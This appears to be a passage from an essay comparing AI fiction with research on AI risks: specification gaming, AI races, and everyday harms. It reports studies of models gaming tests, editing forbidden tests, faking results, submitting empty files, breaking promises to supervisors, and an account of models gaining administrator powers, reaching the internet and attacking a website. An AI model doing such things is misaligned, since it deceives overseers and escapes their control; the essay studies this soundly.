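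The systems in these early cases learned only what they needed about boats or balls to score well. Current language models have learned a great deal about what people want, but they still exploit scores. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, describes its tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled a feature that the scoring system needed to measure running time, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

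o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs across one large collection of tasks, but in every run of one research task, possibly because o3 could read the entire scoring program for that task.

Cheating rose in more recent models and then fell. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 runs in which a model had passed a test. They counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed how the model had cheated, that the cheating was relevant to the grade, and that the model had cheated knowingly. They waived the last condition if the act was deceptive in itself. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks that models often passed by looking up the official solution in the project's stored history.

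| Developer | Earlier model | Model with the highest rate | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Each percentage is the share of a model's passed tasks on which it cheated in at least one passing run. Luo and colleagues warn that the models did not all run under the same conditions, so the table can't show how inclined each one is to cheat. But differences in which tasks were counted don't fully explain the recent drop. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four.

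Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. A model that cheats less may therefore look less capable to someone who sees only the scores. GPT-6 Astra showed little of this effect, passing only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol even though the number of tasks with violations fell from 71 to zero.

### Wishes that go wrong

Stories about badly specified goals are much older than computers. In Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and then finds that he can't eat. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. They receive it as compensation after machinery kills their son at work. The enchanted broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* is another example.

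The broom is the best match for the mathematics. At first, every bucket brings the apprentice closer to what he wants, so R and V rise together. Once the basin is full, each further bucket still counts as water carried but makes the flood worse. Someone who watched only the first few minutes would conclude that the broom worked. Developers can make the same mistake when they test a system briefly or only on easy tasks.

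All three stories are famous enough to serve as narrative templates, so specification gaming does have one, at least if the term covers any request that is fulfilled as worded but doesn't achieve what the requester wanted.

### Misdirected machines on screen

Several well-known AI films also depend on a gap between what people want and what a machine pursues.

| Story | What people want (V) | What the machine pursues (R) |
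|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | A successful mission and a living crew | The mission, with its purpose kept secret |
| *WarGames* | A country safe from attack | Victory in a game of nuclear war |
| *I, Robot* | People who are safe and free | Less harm to humanity |
| *M3GAN* | A safe and happy child | The removal of anything that threatens her |
| "Autofac" | Goods for people who need them | Sales |

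HAL's problem in *2001* is closer to a conflict between orders. The sequel *2010* (1984) explains that officials told HAL to conceal the mission's purpose, although its designers built it to report information accurately. HAL isn't exploiting a score, so better measurement wouldn't have helped. The film shows how two reasonable instructions can lead to disaster when nobody checks whether a machine can follow both.

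*WarGames* is a better example. The computer is good at the game, but winning the game isn't the same as defending the country. The film is also one of the few in which learning through repeated play drives the plot, although here learning solves the problem, while in *CoastRunners* it caused it.

Boyd seems wrong to say that the computer in *I, Robot* reads its mission too literally. The film's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, and a literal reading would have stopped the uprising. The computer replaces that law with a broader rule about protecting humanity, then sacrifices individuals to follow it. The film therefore shows a machine reinterpreting its orders, which is a different danger from a machine satisfying a badly specified goal.

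M3GAN starts as a good example, because the doll kills a dangerous dog, which does remove a threat to the child it is meant to protect. Its later violence draws more on horror films about jealous companions, and by the end it attacks its own maker. A viewer could easily conclude that the doll was evil and forget that its instructions were incomplete.

"Autofac", an episode of the anthology series *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, shows specification gaming most clearly. An automated factory keeps making and delivering goods after a war has destroyed society. The characters who try to shut it down learn that they are artificial. The humans its goods were meant for had died out, and the factory built replacements so that it would still have customers. Noessel says the episode illustrates "perverse instantiation", which means fulfilling a goal in a way that defeats the intention behind it.

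Noessel also credits *Person of Interest* with showing the problem and ranks it first in his sample for its fit with the science. He says it also comes closest in the sample to showing how someone develops an AI, although only in flashbacks. More than 10 million people watched the series on Thursday nights, according to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025).

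### What the stories leave out

In most of these stories, a person gives a faulty order, but in real systems the fault often arises in training, before any user has asked for anything. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever earns a reward. The further training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%.

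The increase averaged 301% on programming tasks and 43% on other tasks. The models may have learned to exploit tests during training, much of which consisted of programming problems. They may also have learned a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they had no access to the training records of the leading commercial models.

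*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the same underlying design. The model trained mainly on examples of good answers cheated in 0.6% of runs, while the one trained mainly through reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9%. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause, but it agrees with the results from the four pairs.

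Films also make the failure much more dramatic than it usually is. The tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues included situations that could occur in any office:

- A customer service assistant has to send every customer a link for rating its work. It can raise its average by leaving the link out when a customer is angry.
- A sales assistant is short of its quarterly target. It can reach the target by recording a sale that isn't valid.
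- An assistant has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. It can invent a summary, because the checking program only looks at the format.

None of these cases would draw a large film audience. Each does little damage, but the harm adds up when thousands of copies of a model do the same thing for thousands of companies. A manager might see only that ratings and sales had improved.

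That apparent success is the feature fiction most often omits. Skynet's victims know that something has gone wrong, whereas every run that Luo and colleagues examined had received full marks, and they found the cheating only by going through the records of what the models had done. Automated checking helps but misses many cases. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) asked language models to spot cheating in records known to contain it. The models caught 86–89% of cases on short programming problems and 42–65% on larger ones.

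Specification gaming can also be large in scale. Rogero recounts how OpenAI models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months, first to pass messages and later with administrator powers. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The episode has the secrecy, escape and pursuit of a takeover thriller, but the models were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been given.

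### Why a genie is a misleading picture

Comparing AI to a genie suggests that the machine follows the user's words because it doesn't grasp or care about the user's meaning, and that the natural remedy is to word the wish more carefully. Noessel objects to the comparison because people program an AI, whereas a genie simply comes out of its bottle. But "program" is misleading too, since nobody writes a language model's aims line by line. Developers choose the rewards, and training produces behaviour they may not have foreseen.

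In the experiments, o3 also differed from a literal-minded genie, which would at least have obeyed a request to use only the intended methods. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding instructions to another task, running each version 20 times. The results, which Rogero reproduces, show that o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original wording and in 80% when the instructions included "Please do not cheat." When asked to use only the methods that the designer had probably intended, it cheated in 95%. With so few runs, the rise could be chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem.

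Zhong and colleagues tested this more directly. They altered programming tests to contradict the written description of the task, and told the models to follow the description. A model could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set from real software projects, but only 2.9% in a set of shorter problems. Claude models passed mostly by editing the tests, which the instructions explicitly forbade. Unlike a genie, which grants a wish exactly as worded, these models disobeyed their literal instructions to pass the tests.

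Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants. They trained two copies of o3 on invented documents, using a version from late in its training that hadn't had the safety training that normally follows. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the opposite. Both then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

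The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise in 87% of runs, and the other copy did so in 9%. For a version of o3 from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model became much more sensitive during training to what it believed the grader rewarded. It also had a clear statement of what its developers wanted, and usually acted against that statement when it believed the grader rewarded something else.

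Some evidence supports the idea in genie stories that careful wording can matter a great deal. On one set of short problems, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% when stricter instructions told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On larger software tasks, it still cheated 54% of the time under similar instructions, but giving it a way to hand the task back to a person reduced that to 9%. Genies in stories can rarely return a wish and ask what the person meant.

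Replacing the genie with a scheming criminal would also be wrong. On some tasks, o3 consistently classified its exploits as what the user wanted. Even a model that can recognise cheating when asked may not have been taking the user's intention into account while it worked. Thaman found written reasoning that explained the exploit in 72% of cases, often presenting it as ordinary problem-solving. In one run, a model had to build and evaluate a prediction system. It read the program that would check its work, invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of the system. Its notes described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

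### A familiar warning without a modern plot

That explanation sounds more like an employee under pressure than a genie. Well-known fiction tells this kind of story about people. In the television series *The Wire* (2002–2008), police commanders reclassify serious crimes as minor ones to improve the official figures and make the city appear safer. They understand that the public wants safer streets, but their promotions depend on the statistics.

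How well popular fiction covers specification gaming depends on how much of the problem a story has to explain. The basic warning is famous, but people usually learn it from tales about magic and may not connect it with AI. No equally famous AI story shows the modern version, in which training rewards a system for looking successful. "Autofac" comes close, but it is a single episode of an anthology series, and *Person of Interest* probably reminds most viewers of surveillance.

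Risk lists can hide this gap. The MIT repository groups reward hacking with power-seeking machines, so films about those machines make the whole category look overrepresented. None of the *Terminator* films, for example, shows an AI that gets a perfect score while failing at its intended task.

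## Does fiction show disasters caused by failed coordination?

A coordination failure could lead AI developers to race each other into a disaster even if all of them understood the danger and wanted to avoid it. Each might be willing to slow down if the others did, but afraid to slow down alone.

### Why a race can leave both sides worse off

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between caution and speed. A cautious developer tests a model thoroughly before releasing it, and a fast one releases it and fixes the problems later. Each developer's score reflects its profits, prestige and share of any damage.

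| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If developer B is cautious, developer A scores 3 by being cautious and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A scores 1 by being cautious and 2 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both choose speed and score 2, when both could have scored 3 by being cautious. If only one switched to caution, its score would fall from 2 to 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be cautious doesn't solve it, because each developer scores highest by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

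Now suppose a lone fast developer scores 2.5 instead of 4. Against a cautious rival, A gets 3 with caution and 2.5 with speed, so if both are cautious, neither has a reason to change. But a lone cautious developer still scores only 1, so if both are fast, neither has a reason to change either.

The outcome depends on whether each developer trusts the other to be cautious. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, caution gives A an average of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Speed gives 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Caution is better only if p is above two thirds. Two developers who both prefer mutual caution would still race if each thought the other had only a 50% chance of being cautious. This game is called a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests based on game theory, uses the prisoner's dilemma to represent races for more capable AI and the stag hunt to represent the adoption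 of safe practices.

Inspections can give each developer more reason to trust the other. They can also catch a cheat before it has built much of a lead, which lowers the reward for cheating from 4 towards 2.5. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the second argument about agreements between states, but only for inspections that nobody can compromise. MIT suggests that, within a country, regulation, liability and mandatory insurance could make safety less of a competitive disadvantage.

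Researchers disagree about whether self-interest leads governments to race or cooperate on AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a state cares about its capability relative to its rival's. On that assumption, a state that pauses becomes less secure if its rival continues, even though its own AI is as good as before, so both sides do as little safety work as they can. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. That is plausible if leaders expect the winner to lose control of its own system, because winning would then be worth less than mutual caution.

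*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a longer game. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, for an average of nine rounds. Unsafe development always earns more points in that round, but it adds to the company's chance of losing everything at the end. Two companies that always choose safe development can expect 59 points each. Two that always choose unsafe development can expect 68 each before accounting for the chance of losing everything, so racing leaves both worse off once that chance exceeds about 13%. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. Language models that played the same game followed more extreme strategies than people, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

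An unsafe company in this game risks only its own points. A real AI disaster could also hurt people who had no part in the race, so a real company bears only part of the risk it creates and has less reason to be careful.

### When AI systems fail together

AI systems that act for different people can also fail to coordinate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal choose incompatible ways to reach it. In conflict, systems with different goals reach a result worse than one they could all have accepted. In collusion, systems that should compete cooperate instead, as pricing programs might do to keep petrol expensive.

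Researchers demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one to move right for an emergency vehicle, following American driving rules, and the other to move left, following Indian ones. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each would have behaved correctly among drivers who shared its rule, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

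Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict may get worse, because a more capable system can pursue its owner's interests more effectively against everyone else's. Making every AI do what its owner wants doesn't prevent this when the owners disagree. Most AI films are about one malfunctioning machine, so they don't show this kind of conflict, which requires at least two machines that work properly.

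### Are developers really racing?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to a count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind had signed by the first evening. Many others may not yet have had time to sign.

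On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed within nine hours. But Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down first without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

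In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes to provide that assurance by placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. The next steps would be agreements among companies in democratic countries and then between governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei also argues that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead, because Chinese developers would then overtake them.

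David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he would conclude that they were trying to capture their regulators or influence an election. That test can't show whether they are sincere, because in a prisoner's dilemma a developer that wants mutual caution will also refuse to go first. There are other reasons for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Critics quoted by Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, worry that a slowdown would strengthen the largest companies just as others are trying to catch up.

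Competition doesn't always prevent caution. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies can also compete to be safer. Many recruits choose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. But he concedes that the pressure to cut corners is "very real" and that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's approach encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

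Governments have so far done little to change the rewards. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although the two countries had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

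### Five stories about rivals

Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for structural harm by asking whether a danger would go away if one person behaved differently. The table shows the results of this test for five stories, and whether the danger would go away if a single machine behaved differently.

| Story | Rivals | Would changing one person or machine remove the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | The United States and the Soviet Union | No, only postpone it |
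| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | The United States and the Soviet Union | Mostly |
| The last two *Mission: Impossible* films (2023, 2025) | Every major government | Mostly |
| *Don't Look Up* (2021) | Politicians, broadcasters and a technology company | Probably |
| *Mountainhead* (2025) | Owners of technology companies | Partly |

In *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, which has built a Doomsday Machine. An attack will trigger the machine automatically, and nobody can switch it off. The general ordered the attack, but the machine came out of the arms race. The Soviet ambassador explains that his country could no longer afford to compete and feared that the Americans were building a similar device. The machine deterred nobody because his government hadn't announced it yet. A sane general wouldn't have ordered the attack, but a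 later accident could still have triggered the machine.

The film is therefore a very good story about failed coordination, even though a madman sets off the disaster. As the world ends, another American general worries that the Soviets will have better mine shafts to shelter in. The film's weapon is also relevant today, since Hammond and colleagues include automated deterrence among their case studies of conflict.

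*Colossus* begins with the same rivalry, but the disaster comes from what the two machines decide after they connect. The machines cooperate, which is closer to collusion than to failed coordination. The two governments also cooperate, secretly trying to disable their missiles, but they still lose. Colossus ends the arms race by force, so the film is more about the harm a solution can do than about a failure to find one. In a mock awards speech, Noessel even praises the computer for starting to solve problems that people had failed to solve for thousands of years.

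In two widely seen *Mission: Impossible* films, every government would probably be safer if Ethan Hunt destroyed an AI called the Entity, but none wants to give up the key while a rival might get it. This is a clear prisoner's dilemma. But the Entity means to do harm and deliberately exploits the governments' mistrust, and the threat ends when Hunt captures it. Viewers can enjoy both films without noticing that the governments' behaviour would be dangerous even if the AI were harmless.

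*Don't Look Up* is about a comet, and its director meant it as a satire on climate change, but people also apply it to other ignored warnings, including those about AI. The American president calls off a mission to deflect the comet because a billionaire donor wants to mine it. Incentives matter in the film, since politicians want votes and broadcasters want viewers, but no competitor forces the president to gamble. A more responsible president would probably have saved everyone. The comet is also a natural threat, whereas the participants in an AI race create the danger themselves.

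Jesse Armstrong's HBO film *Mountainhead* comes closest to showing the commercial side of AI. One of its four technology moguls owns a social network whose new AI tools flood the world with convincing fakes and set off violence in many countries. Another owns an AI that can identify fakes, and his company becomes more valuable as the crisis gets worse. For a while, the disaster continues because the first won't withdraw his tools and the second won't hand over his AI, as each holds out for a better deal. Then the film turns into a farce about a murder plot, and the men are so vain and callous that a viewer could easily blame their character rather than their incentives.

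### Stories about companies that race

Few well-known stories are mainly about AI companies racing each other. The companies in *Tron: Ares* compete, but one has a ruthless owner and the other a kind one, so the film suggests the right company needs to win. In *Person of Interest*, a programmer deliberately restricts his AI, and a rival system without such limits nearly destroys it. This is a good picture of the cautious developer who scores 1, although the people behind the rival system are plainly villains.

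The comedy series *Silicon Valley* (2014–2019) probably has the best scene on failed coordination. In the final episode, the founders of a start-up discover that their AI has learned to break encryption. If they withdraw it, a competitor could build the same thing, so they sabotage their own launch to convince everyone that the idea doesn't work. The scene shows why it may not be enough for one company to stop, but it comes at the end of six seasons that most people remember for other things.

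The animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023) spends much more time on a race, in which companies and then governments compete to use digital copies of human minds, partly as weapons. The series had a small audience, and the minds in it are uploaded people rather than AI.

Newer films are about the real AI companies. In *The AI Doc* (2026), several of their leaders discuss the race, but it is a documentary. Luca Guadagnino's drama *Artificial*, shot in 2025, covers the days in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. Most of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which showed how little a board can do to restrain a company when a competitor will hire its entire staff. The episode could make a good story about competition, although it took place mostly inside one company.

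### Does nuclear fiction already cover the problem?

People in the field often compare AI with nuclear weapons. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* likens AI that builds better AI to a runaway chain reaction. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some experts want an agreement like those on nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. If the comparison holds, the public already knows this kind of story from nuclear films. For decades, they have shown how two frightened governments can make each other less safe, sometimes without a madman involved. In *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a missile from an unknown country is heading for Chicago, and officials who follow their procedures have only minutes to decide how to respond.

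The template fits governments well, but even some famous nuclear stories leave out the temptation to race. The computer in *WarGames* learns from noughts and crosses that the only winning move is not to play. Two good players always draw, so neither loses anything by refusing to play. In the two-developer game, however, a developer's score falls from 2 to 1 if it stops while its rival continues. The film explains why nobody should want a nuclear war, but not why sensible people might join a race that makes one more likely.

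Nuclear fiction is much less helpful for understanding companies. A better AI model attracts customers as soon as it is released, whereas a missile earns no money. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and Martin notes that AI shares fell after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Nuclear films also tend to show two leaders who can resolve the crisis by telephone. Companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, which is one reason Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support.

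People can use *Dr. Strangelove* to quickly explain why the United States and China might race to build AI. The race between Anthropic and OpenAI takes longer to explain, because no equally famous story shows customers, investors and employees rewarding the company that moves first. Nuclear films also almost always show ordinary people as victims, whereas many of the people endangered by a commercial AI race also help make speed profitable as customers and shareholders.

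## Which economic and everyday harms does fiction leave out?

Most people are more likely to be harmed by AI as employees, customers, patients or neighbours of a data centre than in an AI takeover. Fiction does cover some of these everyday harms, though critics often say it ignores them. *Metropolis* (1927) is about machines and class, and *Minority Report* (2002) is one of the most famous films about arresting people because of a prediction. Several well-known stories are about surveillance, but hardly any are about losing a job to AI.

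### Losing work to software

AI can eliminate jobs, worsen them or lower their pay, while the gains go to the software's owners. The American creative industries may be an early case. *Creative Jobs Have Plummeted Amid the AI Boom* (Gil, 2026) reports that film, television, publishing, graphic design and similar fields lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year. These industries last lost jobs at this rate in the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but there is no recession now. Joseph Politano, the economist behind the figures, doesn't attribute all the losses to AI, because media companies have also merged, film production has moved abroad and influencers have become more popular.

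A columnist in The Irish Times complained in 2024 that death by robot is everywhere on screen, while midlife redundancy is "a little too ordinarily depressing" to interest writers. Noessel's list of missing stories also includes upheaval in the labour market.

Some fiction does show machines taking people's jobs, if we include older machines and subplots. In "The Brain Center at Whipple's", a 1964 episode of *The Twilight Zone*, a factory owner replaces his staff with machines, and then a robot takes his own job. In Tim Burton's *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* (2005), Charlie's father screws caps onto toothpaste tubes until a machine replaces him, and he later gets a better job repairing it. That film had a huge audience, but few people would mention it in an argument about unemployment.

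Taika Waititi's *Klara and the Sun* may come closer to showing economic harm. *How Klara and the Sun warns of a future where humans compete* (Orlando, 2026) describes the film as a warning about using AI to replace people in a society obsessed with perfection. In Kazuo Ishiguro's original novel, a machine has taken an engineer's job, but the plot is more about whether a robot could take the place of his sick daughter.

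### Who owns the machines

Power can become centralized without anyone seizing it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI called this unintended and changed the chatbot's instructions, but the episode showed how easily an owner's views could reach millions of people. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to the centralization of power. One called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

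For a century, fiction has shown people misusing AI. The ruler of the city in *Metropolis* has an inventor give a robot the face of Maria, whom the workers trust, and uses it to turn them against her ideas. In *Alien* (1979), a company secretly orders a spaceship's computer and an android officer to bring home a deadly creature, even if the crew die. The android does what its owner wants, so this is a story about misuse, although most people remember it as a monster film. Noessel ranks *Alien* second in his sample for its fit with the science.

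In *Elysium* (2013), the rich live on a space station with machines that cure any disease, while robots police the poor on Earth, some of whom work in the factory that builds the robots. At the end, the hero changes the station's computer so that it counts everyone as a citizen, and the robots immediately start to serve them. The film shows clearly how much depends on whose orders the machines follow, but it makes redistribution look as easy as updating software. Noessel lists fair sharing of AI's benefits among the demands that no title illustrated. Since *Elysium* is mainly about this, he must have left the film out or interpreted it differently.

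The owners of technology companies have recently become more prominent on screen. In *Tech CEOs*, Siegler (2026) counts four films from autumn 2026 with technology leaders as antagonists, including *Artificial*, the drama about OpenAI, and the documentary *Musk*. In *Silicon Valley's horror shows*, Pandey (2026) finds that Hollywood's portrayal of these leaders is getting darker. These films could make concentrated power a familiar subject, but a film about a founder's personality can easily neglect what would happen under a kinder founder.

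### Machines that judge people

AI discriminates when it treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or sex, or works less well for some groups than for others. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to join a lawsuit that accuses the software company Workday of screening out older people, which Workday denies. The Delphi panel rated health care highly vulnerable to discrimination, loss of privacy and overreliance.

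Films about automated justice come closest to this danger. The police in *Minority Report* arrest people for murders they haven't committed yet, and the plot would work as well if software made the predictions. The title refers to a prediction that disagrees with the others and that officials conceal from the accused, so the film is partly about people's right to know and challenge the evidence against them.

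In *Mercy*, the accused cannot appeal the AI judge's decision to a human court. Eight years before the film came out, Noessel found no story about the right to appeal. *Elysium* has a smaller example, in which a mechanical parole officer extends the hero's parole without listening to his explanation.

These films are about individuals who know that a machine has wronged them. Discrimination is harder to see because it usually shows up only when someone compares many decisions, and a rejected applicant sees only their own. Noessel found the demand for unbiased AI reflected on screen, but no famous title seems to be mainly about AI bias.

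One of the best stories about a system that works worse for some groups is "Racial Sensitivity" (2009), an episode of the sitcom *Better Off Ted*, which lasted only two seasons. A company installs sensors to control its lights and doors, but they can't detect black employees. Rather than remove the sensors, the managers hire white people to follow their black colleagues around.

Noessel also found nothing about who is liable when AI causes harm, and he argues that AI on screen is always reliable. *RoboCop* is a well-known counterexample. Its police robot shoots an executive, and the man in charge of the robot dismisses the shooting as a glitch. The scene shows an unreliable machine and, briefly, a company that expects to face no consequences.

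### Watching, deceiving and depending

Privacy is probably the everyday harm that fiction covers best. MIT's definition of this harm includes AI systems that work out private information without a person's consent. In *Minority Report*, advertisements scan the hero's eyes and call him by name. In "Joan Is Awful", a 2023 episode of *Black Mirror*, a streaming service uses AI and data from a woman's phone to turn her private life into a drama, which she had agreed to in terms and conditions she never read. People can also refer to Big Brother, from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, although he needs no AI. The watchers in these stories are governments and companies, but individuals can also use AI to work out private information. In April 2025, users found that OpenAI's o3 could often tell where a photograph was taken from small details in the background, so anyone with a subscription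 could have used it to locate a stranger.

Fraud appears in famous films, though rarely as the main subject. In July 2025, the US State Department warned diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and had contacted three foreign ministers. The robot Maria in *Metropolis* is an early fictional example of such impersonation. In *The Terminator*, the machine imitates the voice of Sarah Connor's mother on the telephone to find out where Sarah is hiding, but few people remember the film for that scene. In the *Black Mirror* episode "Shut Up and Dance" (2016), hackers manipulate people by blackmailing them with recordings from their own webcams, but the hackers don't need AI.

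Chatbots also spread false information without anyone intending it. In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a report it had prepared with the help of AI. The report cited research that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Machines in films often lie but rarely make honest mistakes. HAL in 2001: A Space Odyssey may be the best-known exception. It reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail, and when the astronauts find nothing wrong with it, HAL blames human error. Viewers still argue about whether HAL was mistaken or lying, and the murders that follow make the incident easy to forget.

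Overreliance includes emotional dependence as well as misplaced trust. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. *Her* is the obvious story about such dependence. *M3GAN* also begins with it, as a girl's busy aunt lets a doll do much of the parenting. No equally famous film is about misplaced trust in the workplace, such as a doctor accepting a program's wrong diagnosis.

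### Electricity, water and land

AI harms the environment mainly through the energy, water and materials that data centres and their hardware require. *Drought, dispossession, and data centers* (Spotted Elk, 2025) describes several disputes over data centres. In Tucson, Arizona, nearly 1,000 people came to a council meeting after reporters revealed that officials had secretly planned an Amazon data centre in a region short of water. In South Memphis, Tennessee, residents blamed breathing problems on the fossil fuels that power xAI's servers. Arizona's utility regulator approved an 8% rise in electricity rates to meet demand from data centres, but rejected a plan to extend the supply on the Navajo Nation, where nearly 13,000 households have no electricity.

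Some researchers think the problem is exaggerated. In an interview (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley argues that data centres don't use especially large amounts of resources and that a bestselling book overestimated AI's water use a thousandfold. Even if he is right about total resource use, the residents of South Memphis could still be right about their air, because totals don't show where the damage occurs.

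In A24's *Eddington* (2025), the mayor of a small town in New Mexico tries to attract an AI data centre during the Covid pandemic. The sheriff runs against him, and their feud turns violent. Flew points out in *It's important to try and find the humanity* that construction continues unimpeded throughout. The film ends with the sheriff, now severely disabled, attending the data centre's opening ceremony. The plot cleverly shows a harm that advances while people are busy with something else, but it also keeps the data centre in the background for most of the film. *Eddington* divided critics at Cannes and did poorly at the box office.

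Among the most famous films, *The Matrix* comes closest to depicting AI's demand for energy, since its machines farm people for it. But they do so because humans blacked out the sky to cut off their solar power, and few viewers would connect this to local electricity bills.

### People who use AI as a weapon

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to have Chinese state support had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. The experts rated national security among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. One said that the sector could be a target of AI attacks and that an AI failure there could set off an international crisis.

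*Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014) is probably the best-known story of this kind. Conspirators inside a security agency use an algorithm to identify people who might later oppose them, and plan to kill those people from flying warships. The software works as the conspirators intend, and the heroes have to stop them as well as the ships.

No famous film seems to be about someone who uses an AI to help design a disease. But films such as *12 Monkeys* (1995), in which a laboratory worker spreads a virus that kills most of humanity, have shown someone releasing one. AI might give more people the knowledge to carry out such an attack.

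### What 25 scholars said was missing

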